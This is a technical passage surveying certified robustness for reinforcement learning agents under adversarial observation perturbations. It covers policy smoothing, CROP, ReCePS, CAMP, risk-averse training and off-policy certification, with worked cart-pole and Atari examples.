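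The theorem assumes nothing about how the environment works or how the policy computes its actions. It also covers policies with memory and agents that see only part of the state, which are difficult for verification tools that work through a network layer by layer.

### What the formula guarantees

For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. With a budget of σ, the guaranteed probability of success is Φ(0.645), or 0.74, and with a budget of 2σ it is Φ(−0.355), or 0.36. The table lists the guarantee for some other values.

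| Success without attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Small increases in p raise the guarantee substantially when p is already high. At B = 2σ, increasing p from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the guarantee from 0.36 to 0.63.

More noise makes B/σ smaller but also makes the task harder. Suppose the budget B is 0.4, σ is 0.2 and the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, which guarantees a success rate of at least 36 per cent. If doubling σ to 0.4 left the agent's success rate unchanged, the guarantee would rise to 74 per cent. If the success rate dropped to 80 per cent, the guarantee would be 44 per cent, and if it dropped to 50 per cent, the guarantee would be 16 per cent. Doubling the noise therefore raises the guarantee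 only if the agent still succeeds more than 74 per cent of the time.

### From thresholds to the expected return

Few tasks simply end in success or failure. To bound an expected return, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula at every possible threshold and add up the results:

1. Run the smoothed policy for m episodes without an attacker, with fresh noise at every step, and record the returns.
2. For each threshold x, calculate the fraction of episodes whose return was at least x.
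3. Subtract √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) from every fraction. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the results are lower bounds on the true probabilities at all thresholds at once, with confidence 1 − α.
4. Put each lower bound through the formula Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).
5. Calculate the area under the resulting curve. For returns that are never negative, the area under the probability of reaching x, taken over all x, is the expected return.

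In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) write the last stage as a sum. They sort the recorded returns, multiply the gap between each return and the next lower one by the guaranteed probability of reaching the higher one, and add the products.

Suppose that in 10,000 episodes of cart-pole, 2 per cent end with a score of 50, 8 per cent with 100 and 90 per cent with 200. The average score is 189. At 95 per cent confidence, the amount to subtract is 0.0136.

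| Threshold | Fraction reaching it | Lower bound | Guarantee at B = σ | Guarantee at B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.986 | 0.887 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.966 | 0.797 | 0.433 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.886 | 0.582 | 0.214 |

The certified return at B = σ is 50 × 0.887 + 50 × 0.797 + 100 × 0.582, or about 142. At B = 2σ it is about 72. Using the full distribution gives a higher bound than using the average alone. The lower bounds in the table imply an average of at least 186 out of 200, and with only that information, the same formula would give a certified return of about 137 at B = σ.

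Sampling error matters more for large budgets. With 10,000 episodes, the subtraction keeps every lower bound at or below 0.986, even for an agent that never fails. The formula reduces 0.986 to one half at a budget of about 2.2σ, so a perfect agent can't be certified for more than half its score at larger budgets.

For cart-pole, Kumar's group reduced this loss by estimating the chance of surviving to each of the 200 steps separately, with an exact method for yes-or-no outcomes. Each estimate must hold with 99.975 per cent confidence for all 200 to hold together with 95 per cent confidence. Even so, a perfect agent would keep a guarantee of one half up to about 3.1σ, and the certificates in the experiment were slightly higher.

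If returns can be negative, the calculation also needs a known lowest possible return, because, to be safe, it assigns the probability removed in the third stage to the worst outcome. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) bounds a risk-averse measure of return, which penalises variation as well as a low average.

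### Why long episodes weaken the bound

An attacker who can make a change of Euclidean length e at every step has a total budget of e√T over T steps. The guarantee is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e√T/σ). If e is a tenth of σ and the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, however long the episode lasts, the guarantee is about Φ(1.645 − 0.1√T).

| Steps | Total budget | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
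| 25 | 0.5σ | 0.87 |
| 100 | σ | 0.74 |
| 400 | 2σ | 0.36 |
| 900 | 3σ | 0.09 |
| 2,500 | 5σ | 0.0004 |

To keep the guarantee at 0.74 when an episode becomes four times as long, the agent would have to double the noise at every step and still succeed as often.

In cart-pole, shifting all four readings by 0.05 for 200 steps takes a budget of 1.41, so a guarantee of 0.74 would need σ = 1.41. The episode ends when the pole tilts by 0.21 radians, and the noise in the angle reading would be almost seven times that limit. Images have the same problem. In an 84 × 84 Pong frame with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, gives a change of length 84/255, or 0.33. Over 100 frames this comes to 3.3, so σ would have to be more than three times the difference between black and white.

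In some tasks this collapse is real, and not just a result of the conversion to an episode budget, which ignores that an attacker with a per-step limit can't use the whole budget at once. Suppose the true reading is always 0, σ is 1, and at each of 100 steps the agent moves by the amount of its noisy reading. It succeeds if its final position is below 16.45. Random noise alone gives the final position a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time. An attacker who adds 0.1 to every reading moves the average final position by 10 and reduces the chance of success to 74 per cent. A better bound for per-step attackers would therefore have to exclude tasks in which small errors accumulate like this.

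### The experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four short tasks and a full game of Pong, training every agent with noise. They used a deep Q-network for three of the short tasks and a different algorithm for the fourth, Mountain Car, which has continuous actions. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Their version didn't penalize fuel use, so the return was 1 if the car reached its destination and 0 if it didn't.

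The last column of the table is the running time per episode multiplied by 10,000, the number of episodes used to compute each 95 per cent confidence bound. This assumes that the episodes run one after another on the same graphics processor.

| Task | What the certificate bounds | Length of an episode | Time for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Steps balanced | Up to 200 steps | 22–33 minutes |
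| One-round Pong | Chance of winning the point | About 100 steps | 1.1–1.3 hours |
| Freeway | Game score | 250 steps | 3.8 hours |
| Mountain Car | Chance of reaching the destination | Up to 999 steps | 1.9–2.5 hours |
| Full Pong | Game score | Until one side has 21 goals | 11–13 hours |

The Atari games carried out the agent's actions with some randomness. Without it, an agent could have memorised a winning sequence of moves and ignored the screen, which would have made it immune to false observations without solving the problem.

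The agents chose actions from several recent frames, five in cart-pole and four in the Atari games. The attacker could change each frame only once, when it first appeared, and the agent kept the altered frame in memory. The certificates therefore don't cover an attacker who can change frames already in memory.

The group compared the certified returns with the returns of ordinary agents under an attack that suits this threat model. The attack used its budget only at steps where it could make the agent take a much worse action, according to the agent's own Q-values. The certified returns were higher in cart-pole and one-round Pong, but the group didn't report the same result for Freeway or Mountain Car.

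The comparison in cart-pole depends partly on how fragile the ordinary agent was. An ordinary agent given five frames was much easier to attack than one given a single frame, probably because its input had 20 numbers instead of four. Smoothing also passed the test with the single-frame agent, but only for large attack budgets.

The attack on smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificates allowed for, but it was handicapped because it averaged the Q-values over 128 random noise vectors and looked for a change that would make a bad action look best on average. The agent acts on a single noise vector, which the attacker can't predict, so it often takes a different action from the one with the highest average Q-value. The limited damage is therefore weak evidence of how much the certificates underestimate these agents.

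The method failed in full Pong, where the smoothed agent's certified score was no longer higher than an ordinary agent's score under attack. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the worst case behind the formula, in which one false observation can ruin all later rewards. In Pong, only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over between rounds, so a mistake in one round has little effect on the others. To do the same damage in every round, the attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The formula accounts only for the larger budget, and a longer game doesn't enable the agent to tolerate more noise.

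Suppose a game has 25 independent rounds and the agent wins each with probability 0.95. An attacker who perturbs every round by 0.5σ uses 2.5σ in total. The formula guarantees that the agent still wins each round with probability at least 0.87 if we apply it to one round at a time. For the whole game, it must account for the total shift of 2.5σ, which reduces the highest lower bound possible with 10,000 sampled games from 0.986 to 0.39. The certificate for the whole game could therefore guarantee no more than a 39 per cent chance of reaching any score above the minimum, even if the agent had won every round of every sampled game.

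### Why the formula cannot be improved without more information

Kumar and colleagues also proved that their formula is tight by describing a one-step game in which an attacker achieves it exactly. The policy takes action 1 if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is at most σΦ⁻¹(p) above the true value, and action 2 otherwise. Only action 1 earns the reward. Without an attack, the agent earns it with probability p. An attacker who adds B to the first coordinate reduces this probability to the guaranteed value, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

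Any formula that gave a higher guarantee from p, B and σ alone would be wrong for this game. The same argument works for expected returns. In a one-step game where the return falls steadily as the first noisy coordinate rises, adding B to that coordinate is the worst attack for every threshold. We can choose how the return falls to produce any distribution of unattacked returns, and the attack then lowers the expected return to the area calculated by the algorithm. So even knowing the full distribution of returns without an attack is not enough to improve the bound.

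*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless reports higher certified returns from the same kind of data, with the largest gains in Freeway. The one-step game rules out such gains when the distribution of returns is known, so a valid improvement must come from handling sampling error better or from using further information about the task or the policy.

Such information often exists. In full Pong, a proof could use the weak dependence between rounds. In Atari games, pixel values have fixed limits, so an attacker can't add a large number to a single coordinate. A proof could also use the policy's weights to show that the policy reacts smoothly to its input. But each extra fact restricts the certificate to tasks or policies for which that fact is true, whereas the formula applies to all tasks and policies.

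### The policy, the noise and the environment the guarantee covers

The certificate covers only the policy with noise. Without noise, σ is 0, so B/σ is infinite for any positive budget B and the guaranteed probability is zero.

A high score with noise doesn't imply that the original policy is safe without it. Suppose a cart-pole policy works well except when the reported pole angle is within 0.0001 of 0.05 radians, where it pushes the wrong way. With σ = 0.2, the noisy reading lands in that range less than once in 2,000 steps, so the flaw barely lowers the smoothed policy's reward. If the operator switches off the noise, an attacker can make the agent push the wrong way at every step by reporting an angle of 0.05.

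An operator who wants the guarantee therefore has to accept the noise's effect on performance all the time, even when nobody is attacking. Wang and colleagues report that a randomised agent's certified return is significantly lower than the return the same agent can earn without noise. Another option is to train with noise and then switch it off, which gives up the guarantee. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) does this for four simulated robots sharing a grid, with a training term that uses noise to enlarge the certified radius of their actions. Without noise, the trained policies succeed about 95 per cent of the time when nobody attacks, but Ahmed notes that the certificate does not apply to them.

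The guarantee also requires the attacker to choose each change before the agent draws its noise for that step, though the attacker may know all the earlier noise. Suppose the true reading is 0, σ is 1, and the agent succeeds if its noisy reading is between −1.96 and 1.96. Without an attack, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. An attacker with a budget of 1 who can't see the noise can reduce this to 83 per cent, which is well above the guaranteed 74 per cent. An attacker who sees the noise first can always push the reading away from 0, reducing the success rate to 66 per cent. The guarantee would therefore fail if the attacker could predict the agent's random numbers or access the observation after the agent has added its noise.

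Finally, the theorem makes no assumptions about the environment, but the episodes used to estimate p have to come from the real task or a faithful simulator. The formula can amplify errors in p. If an agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time in a simulator but only 90 per cent of the time in reality, the true guarantee at B = σ is 0.61, not 0.74. The confidence level accounts for bad luck in sampling, not for a simulator with the wrong friction or unrealistic starting positions.

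Collecting the episodes in the real world avoids this error but can be slow or dangerous. Ten thousand one-minute drives would take about 167 hours, and the vehicle would be steering on deliberately noisy readings. Records of past driving would avoid the danger, but they usually come from other policies.

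## Certifying policies that were trained to be robust

Tests against known attacks can't show how much of a trained agent's robustness would survive a better attack. Smoothing offers a second measurement, a bound that anyone can compute by adding noise to a finished agent's observations. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) computed such bounds for nine kinds of agent, including ordinary deep Q-networks, adversarially trained ones, RADIAL, CARRL and SA-DQN, the Q-network version of the 2020 sensitivity penalty. Later work has tried to raise the bounds by improving the calculations or by training agents specifically for certification.

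### A safe radius for each action

CROP's simplest certificate covers one action. A program makes many noisy copies of an observation s and averages the Q-network's outputs over them. Call the average for action a Q̃(s, a), and suppose that all Q-values lie between Vmin and Vmax. The agent takes the action with the highest average, a₁. If the runner-up is a₂, no change to the observation of Euclidean length below

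r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)], where qᵢ = (Q̃(s, aᵢ) − Vmin)/(Vmax − Vmin),

can alter the choice. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, each average obeys the same limit as a probability, so a shift of length d changes Φ⁻¹(q) by at most d/σ. The attacker may be able to lower the first average and raise the second at the same time, which is why the formula halves the gap.

Suppose the values run from 0 to 200 and the two averages are 160 and 100. Then q₁ is 0.8 and q₂ is 0.5, and with σ = 0.1 the certified radius is 0.042. A larger σ would increase the radius if the averages stayed the same, but the added noise usually brings them closer together, which reduces it.

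Nobody knows the exact range of a network's outputs. Wu's group estimated the range from sampled episodes and clipped any output outside it. The certificate covers the clipped network, so it stays valid even if the estimate is poor.

Sampling error matters more. With 10,000 noisy copies and 95 per cent confidence, each average is uncertain by about 1.2 per cent of the range, so CROP can certify an action only if its average leads by about 2.4 per cent of the range. Many good decisions have smaller leads. In cart-pole, for example, one wrong push is easy to correct, so the two Q-values might be 99 and 98 on a scale from 0 to 100. Even if the network preferred the same action for all 10,000 copies, CROP would not certify that action, whereas a policy that took a majority vote would get a certified radius of more than 3σ.

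The theorem also assumes an exact average over all noise, while a real agent averages a finite sample. An attack just inside the radius can leave the exact averages for the top two actions almost equal, and the agent may then choose the wrong one because of sampling error. CROP's agent can't abstain, so it takes the top-rated action even when the ratings are this close. Averaging 10,000 noisy copies took between 2 and 9 seconds per step, which is too slow for most robots, and a smaller sample makes a wrong choice more likely.

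### Two routes to a bound on return

One of CROP's methods for bounding the return runs whole episodes with one noise draw per step, much as policy smoothing does. The attacker may make a change of length ε at each of H steps, so the total budget is ε√H.

To bound the expected return, Wu and colleagues subtract

(Jmax − Jmin) × √(2/π) × ε√H/σ

from the average return in noise, where Jmin and Jmax are the lowest and highest possible returns. In the earlier cart-pole example, the average was 189 out of 200. With a total budget of σ, this method subtracts 160, and the allowance for sampling error leaves a bound of about 27. Kumar's calculation gives 142 for the same episodes. Wu's group calls its expectation bound too loose for practical use.

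Their percentile bound is much better. It guarantees that the median return under attack is at least as high as the return at the Φ(−ε√H/σ) quantile of the unattacked episodes. When the total budget ε√H equals σ, that is the 16th percentile. In the example, 90 per cent of episodes scored 200, so the median under attack is still 200. But almost half of all episodes could end in disaster without lowering the median. And because 10,000 episodes can't establish a percentile rarer than about 1 in 3,300, the method certifies nothing about the median beyond a total budget of about 3.4σ, which is only 0.15σ per step in a 500-step episode.

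Wu and colleagues proved these percentile bounds only for an attacker who fixes every change in advance. Kumar's theorem, with B = ε√H, gives the same formula for attackers who react to earlier noise, so the published bounds hold against them too.

The other method uses the single-action certificates to search every sequence of actions the attacker could force. It extends the radius formula to the third-best action, the fourth-best and so on, which gives a list of possible actions for each state and each ε. Suppose an unattacked episode returns 10 and the smallest radius at any of its steps is 0.03, so no smaller attack changes its actions. At 0.03 the attacker can force a different action at one step, and the search follows the resulting episode to its end, where the return is 6. At 0.05 the attacker can force another change that leads to a return of 4, and no further changes are possible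 below 0.08. The certified return is therefore 10 for ε below 0.03, 6 from there to 0.05, and 4 from there to 0.08.

This search covers reactive attackers because it includes every sequence of actions they could force the policy to take. It needs a deterministic environment that can return to earlier states, and the result applies to only one starting state. If rewards are never negative, the program can abandon a branch once its total reward reaches the lowest found so far. The number of branches can still grow exponentially, and some searches took four to five days.

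Wu's group searched 200 steps in the Atari games but only 10 in cart-pole and Highway, a motorway driving simulation. Ten steps is a weak test in cart-pole, because even an agent that always pushes the same way keeps the pole up for about nine.

Another weakness is that overall confidence falls as the search covers more states. Each state's certificate holds with 95 per cent confidence, and CROP's formula gives 0.95ᴺ for the whole search, where N is the number of states in which the attacker could act. This is below 50 per cent for 14 states and close to zero for 200. Wu and colleagues argue that real attackers can usually alter only a few steps, but their threat model allows changes at every step. A moderate amount of extra sampling would fix the problem. For 200 states, raising the confidence at each state to 99.975 per cent gives 95 per cent overall, and needs about 2.8 times as many noisy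 copies for the same margin of error.

### How the trained agents ranked

SA-DQN comes in two versions, one trained with a gradient search and the other with computed limits on the network's output. The table lists the agents with the best certificates in each task.

| Task | Largest action radii | Highest bounds on return |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | RADIAL, for σ up to 1 | RADIAL |
| Pong | SA-DQN with computed limits | SA-DQN |
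| Cart-pole | CARRL, as noise increases | CARRL or RADIAL |
| Highway | CARRL with little noise; SA-DQN with gradient search over the widest range of noise | CARRL with little noise; RADIAL with more |

On Freeway, the tree search ranked five training methods from strongest to weakest certificate: RADIAL, SA-DQN with computed bounds, SA-DQN with gradient search, ordinary adversarial training, and training with random noise. This ranking broadly agrees with earlier attack tests. Methods that penalise sensitivity directly had better certificates than ordinary adversarial training.

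The ranking depends on the noise level, however. In Freeway, RADIAL's certified radius peaked at about 1.6 with σ = 1 and then fell, while the radii of both SA-DQN agents kept growing and passed 2.0 at σ = 4. SA-DQN therefore has the larger radius when each agent uses its best noise level. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a budget of 1.6 can turn at most two pixels from black to white.

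At σ = 4, the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel is four times the difference between black and white, yet the RADIAL and SA-DQN agents played Freeway as well as before. Averaging over 10,000 noisy copies may recover some of the picture. But an agent can also score in Freeway by ignoring the screen and always moving forward, and no change to the screen can affect such an agent. High certificates in this game may therefore reflect how little visual information an agent needs.

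In Pong, the certified radius is largest as the ball approaches the agent's paddle. It is smallest just after the serve or when the ball has left the screen. At those moments every action has nearly the same value, so the agent's choice is easy to change but hardly matters. These harmless moments still lower the average radius over all steps. They also increase the computation needed for the tree search, since each one can open new branches, and the search produced useful bounds only for small attacks.

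CROP also compared its bounds with agents' returns under a ten-step gradient attack. For many attack sizes, the tree-search bound equaled the return under attack. When the two are equal and the certificate is valid, the bound is the exact worst case for that starting state. In other cases, agents that did equally well under attack had very different certificates.

A lower certificate in such a pair may reveal a weakness that the attack missed, or the bound may be looser for that agent. The certificate also applies to the smoothed agent, which is the agent with noise added. An ordinary Freeway agent plays badly with noise that was absent from its training, and this lowers its certificate whether or not an attacker could exploit the agent without added noise. The ranking is therefore most useful to someone who plans to deploy the smoothed agents.

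Stable actions don't guarantee a good return either. In cart-pole, one adversarially trained agent, GradDQN, tolerated a lot of noise but had the lowest bound on return in the tree search.

### Divergences and other kinds of attack

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, by Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, presents ReCePS, a method that bounds the average return without splitting it into thresholds. A policy with added noise produces a distribution p over episodes, and an attack changes p to another distribution q. An f-divergence measures the difference between them as the average of f(q/p) under p, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Gaussian noise limits how large this divergence can be for a given attack budget. The lowest average return among all distributions q within that limit is therefore a lower bound on the average return under attack.

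There are infinitely many such distributions, but the problem has an equivalent form with two unknown numbers:

bound = max over ν > 0 and t of ν × {t − D − E[f*(t − J/ν)]}.

Here D is the limit on the divergence, J is the return of an unattacked noisy episode, and f*(y) is the maximum of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0. A program estimates the expectation E from sampled episodes. If the expectation is exact, any permitted ν and t give a valid bound, so an imperfect search for them only loosens the bound.

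For ℓ1 attacks, ReCePS uses the total variation distance between p and q. Li and colleagues, who extend the method to risk-averse agents, prove that this distance is at most 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1 for an ℓ1 budget of ε. When ε = σ, the bound is 0.383. In the worst case for the cart-pole example, 38.3 per cent of episodes then drop from a score of 200 to the lowest score, 50, and the average falls from 189 to about 132.

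Kumar's ℓ2 certificate already covers this attack, because the ℓ2 length of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 length, so a guarantee for an ℓ2 budget of σ also holds for an ℓ1 budget of σ. It also gives a higher bound, which is 154 in this example with exact probabilities.

Li's group states its method for every ℓp norm with finite p, and calculates as if the attacker acted only at the first step. That simplification is safe for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms used in its experiments, but not for p above 2. With an ℓ4 budget of ε, an attacker can change one reading by ε/2 at each of 16 steps. The whole attack then has a Euclidean length of 2ε, twice the length of an attack that spends the same budget on one reading at the first step.

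For ℓ2 attacks, ReCePS, the method from Mu and colleagues, uses the hockey-stick divergence, which measures how far q exceeds a chosen multiple of p. Its reported advantage over Kumar's bounds appears at larger budgets and shrinks as σ grows. Because ReCePS uses no extra information about the task or the policy, any real gain must come from how it handles sampling error. Kumar's method subtracts an allowance for this error at every threshold and then applies Φ, which can magnify the allowance, whereas ReCePS applies a single allowance to the final expectation.

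The ReCePS calculation also needs the lowest possible return. Using the lowest sampled return instead gives zero probability to failures too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose an agent fails on average once in 20,000 undisturbed episodes. A sample of 10,000 episodes has a 61 per cent chance of containing no failures, but an attacker with a budget of 3σ could raise the failure rate to 19 per cent.

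ReCePS introduces a guarantee against attacks that replace the agent's actions. The ℓ0 budget is the number of actions that the attacker may change. As a defence, the agent sometimes deliberately takes a different action from the one its policy chose. ReCePS tests this in cart-pole at rates of 16 and 30 per cent. At 16 per cent, one changed action makes a given sequence of actions at most 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 times as likely. For ten changes the factor is about 16 million, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows. The defence also makes the agent push the wrong way at about one step in six, whether or not it is under attack.

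### Training aimed at the certificate

A better policy can raise the certified return even when the formula can't be improved. In 2024, Sun, Gao and Weng introduced S-DQN and S-PPO, training methods for smoothed agents. Wang and colleagues describe their approach as denoising, which cleans up a noisy observation before the policy acts on it. The denoiser counts as part of the policy, so Kumar's theorem still applies. The denoiser can recover ordinary performance only to the extent that the noise leaves the necessary information in the observation.

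CAMP, the training method of Wang's group, starts from CROP's radius formula. In that formula, a larger gap between the two highest Q-values gives a larger action radius, so CAMP penalises gaps that fall short of a target. Adding this penalty to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate its values. CAMP therefore trains a reference network in the usual way on noisy observations, and trains a second network to imitate the reference network's action preferences while widening the gaps. Because Kumar's method computes the certificate after training, from 10,000 noisy episodes, a badly chosen penalty can lower the certified return but can't invalidate it.

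Wang and colleagues compared CAMP with plain training in noise. The largest gain came in cart-pole with five frames and σ = 0.4, where CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1. At a budget of 1, or 2.5σ, even a perfect agent can be certified for only about 150 of the 200 points, so the plainly trained agent's certified return was at most about 75. At a budget of 0.2, it was at most 100, which by Kumar's formula means the agent averaged no more than about 140 in noise without an attack. Much of CAMP's gain may therefore come from playing better in noise.

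The measured gaps are consistent with this. Across 10,000 games of cart-pole, the smallest gap between the two Q-values was zero for the older agents and at most about 0.0002 for CAMP's agents. CAMP barely changed the closest decisions, so its benefit must come from more typical ones. Its gains were smaller in the Atari games. In Freeway, they were clearest for budgets between 0.15 and 0.4, with σ at 0.05 or 0.1.

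The extra penalty costs little ordinary performance. Without noise in training or testing, CAMP and plain training scored as follows:

| Task | CAMP | Plain training |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, one frame | 200.0 | 199.9 |
| Cart-pole, five frames | 195.8 | 199.5 |
| One-round Pong, share of points won | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Freeway | 4.0 | 4.0 |

These agents act without noise, so they have no certificate. The table also doesn't show the return that a certified agent loses to noise. Training took about twice as long in most tasks; for Freeway, it went from 14.6 to 29.8 hours on a GPU.

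### Caution in training

Li and colleagues raise the certified return by training agents to avoid risk. Instead of the expected return E[X], their agents maximise

(1/β) × log E[exp(βX)], with β < 0,

which is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. If a policy returns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, its mean is 0.9, but with β = −0.7 this measure gives 0.86. The agent would rather have a certain 0.88.

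In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, the certified expected return rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. It showed a similar rise and fall in cart-pole and in a task where the agent decides when to repair a deteriorating machine.

In a simplified version, wear rises by one level per step, from 0 up to failure at level 9. A repair costs 2, a failure costs 5, and either one returns the machine to level 0 for the next step. The policy repairs when the reported wear reaches a threshold, and an attacker can shift each report by up to two levels.

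| Repair threshold | Cost per step, no attack | Cost per step, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With a repair threshold of 7, the attacker understates the wear until the machine fails. A threshold of 6 prevents this and adds only 0.04 to the cost per step in normal use. At 3, the attacker overstates the wear and makes the agent pay for constant repairs. Risk-averse training lowers the threshold, which helps until the agent becomes too cautious.

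The gains at large budgets are less certain. Li's group used σ = 0.05 in Lunar Lander and considered budgets up to 1, or 20σ. Even at a budget of 0.2, a disaster that occurs once in a million undisturbed episodes could occur in 23 per cent of attacked ones. No practical sample is large enough to show which policy has fewer disasters that rare, so differences between certified returns at these budgets are weak evidence.

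### Changes outside the norm ball

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that this line of work measures the wrong kind of robustness. Korkmaz altered Atari images in ways that require no knowledge of the agent, such as changing their brightness, blurring them, rotating them slightly or shifting them by a pixel or two. In Pong, the agent scored −20.6 when the image was rotated by 3 degrees and −21, the worst possible score, when it was shifted slightly.

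Such changes can also be harder to notice than an optimised attack. In the game James Bond, a brightness and contrast change reduced the score to 45, compared with 285 under an attack computed from the agent's network. By a standard measure of visual similarity, the altered image was also much closer to the original, at a distance of 0.011 compared with 0.262 for the attack. Korkmaz's main finding is that adversarially trained agents, including some described as certified, were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of these natural changes.

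A certificate bounds the return only for attacks within its stated limit. Korkmaz's changes lie far outside the usual limits, so they don't make the certificates false. The SA-DQN and RADIAL agents in CROP's Atari tests had trained against changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, whereas the brightness change in Pong adds 40/255 to a black pixel. Small shifts are also large in Euclidean distance. If a white bar 8 pixels high moves sideways by one pixel against a black background, 16 pixels change completely, which gives a distance of √16 = 4, compared with best radii of about 2 in Freeway.

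A valid certificate can cover the wrong threat. If a robot's camera is likely to slip, its operator needs a guarantee for shifted images, which a certified radius in pixel values won't provide. Some threats of this kind are easier to certify than arbitrary pixel changes. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction produce only 25 versions of a frame, so a program can check the agent's action on every one, as CARRL did with the possible positions of the ball in Pong. Changes in brightness and contrast involve only two unknown numbers, which a verifier can treat as the network's inputs.

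Korkmaz's comparison also suggests that training an agent to resist tiny pixel changes may make it worse at handling ordinary changes in its view. The certificate won't show this loss because its bound applies only within the norm ball. An operator can detect it only by testing the certified agent and a normally trained one under the changes expected in use.

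## Certifying a fixed policy from logged data alone

To certify a drug-dosing policy by smoothing, a hospital would have to treat thousands of patients based on deliberately noisy readings. Such a trial would be hard to justify, but the hospital may have records of thousands of patients whom its doctors treated using their own judgement. That judgement is the logging policy, meaning the policy that produced the records. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a different policy, the target policy, would perform. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) lists education and recommendation as other fields where trying a new policy can be expensive or unsafe.

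In September 2023, Yao and Du proposed combining off-policy evaluation with smoothing to certify a policy against false observations without running it. Their argument has serious gaps. A different combination of the two methods is valid, but its certificate usually needs far more data than one based on test episodes.

### Reweighting whole episodes

The oldest form of off-policy evaluation is importance sampling. If the target policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take the actions in a recorded episode, that episode counts twice. Write β(a | s) for the logging policy's action probabilities. An episode of H steps then has the weight

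w = [π(a₁ | s₁)/β(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H)/β(a_H | s_H)].

The environment's transition probabilities would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and nobody needs to know them.

Smoothing fits easily into this formula because a smoothed policy draws fresh noise at every step, so it takes each action in a given true state with a definite probability. A program can estimate that probability by running the network on many noisy copies of the recorded observation, without interacting with the environment. If the policy keeps several noisy frames in memory, the noise in one frame affects several actions, so the program has to average the weight of the whole episode over the noise instead.

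Long episodes are a problem because the ratios multiply across steps. Suppose the logging policy chose each cart-pole action by a fair coin toss and the target policy is deterministic. Each matching action doubles the weight and a single mismatch reduces it to zero, so only about one 200-step episode in 10⁶⁰ has nonzero weight. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the curse of horizon and gives an error bound that grows with √(Cᴴ/n), where C is the largest ratio possible at one step, H is the number of steps in an episode and n is the number of episodes. Importance sampling therefore works over long episodes only if the target policy stays very close to the logging policy.

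Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* that, for large n, every estimator of the return distribution has a worst-case error of at least a constant times √(E[w²]/n). Therefore, n/E[w²] roughly measures the effective number of logged episodes. The table gives this number for 10,000 logged episodes with two actions, when the smoothed policy takes its preferred action 90 per cent of the time in every state.

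| Logging policy's probability of the same action | Worth, 50-step episodes | Worth, 200-step episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.85 | about 3,800 | about 210 |
| 0.80 | about 480 | 0.05 |

A difference of ten percentage points per step makes the 200-step logs useless.

### The density ratio and CoinDICE

One can avoid the product by weighting single steps instead of episodes. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its time, discounted by γ, that the target policy would spend taking action a in state s, and let d_D(s, a) be the share of logged steps with that state and action. The density ratio is

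τ(s, a) = d_π(s, a)/d_D(s, a),

and the average of τ × reward over the logs equals (1 − γ)J(π), the policy's normalised value. Suppose 30 per cent of logged steps earned a reward of 1 and the others earned nothing, while the target policy would spend 60 per cent of its discounted time on the rewarded kind. Those steps get a ratio of 2, and the weighted average reward is 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the expected return is 0.6/0.01 = 60.

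Nobody can observe d_π without running the policy, but it has to obey a balance condition. The visits to each state and action must equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. In terms of the logs, every function Q must satisfy

(1 − γ) × E[Q(s₀, a₀)] + E_D[τ(s, a) × (γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))] = 0.

Here s₀ is a starting state, s′ is the recorded next state, and the program draws a₀ and a′ from the target policy. CoinDICE, the method of Dai and colleagues, searches for a τ that satisfies this condition for a family of functions Q. It works when the logging policy is unknown, so it suits records from many doctors who never wrote down how likely they were to choose each treatment.

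CoinDICE computes a confidence interval by reweighting the n logged steps. It allows every weighting whose divergence from equal weights is at most ξ/n, and reports the lowest and highest normalised values that these weightings give. For 95 per cent confidence, ξ is 3.84, a standard value from the chi-squared distribution.

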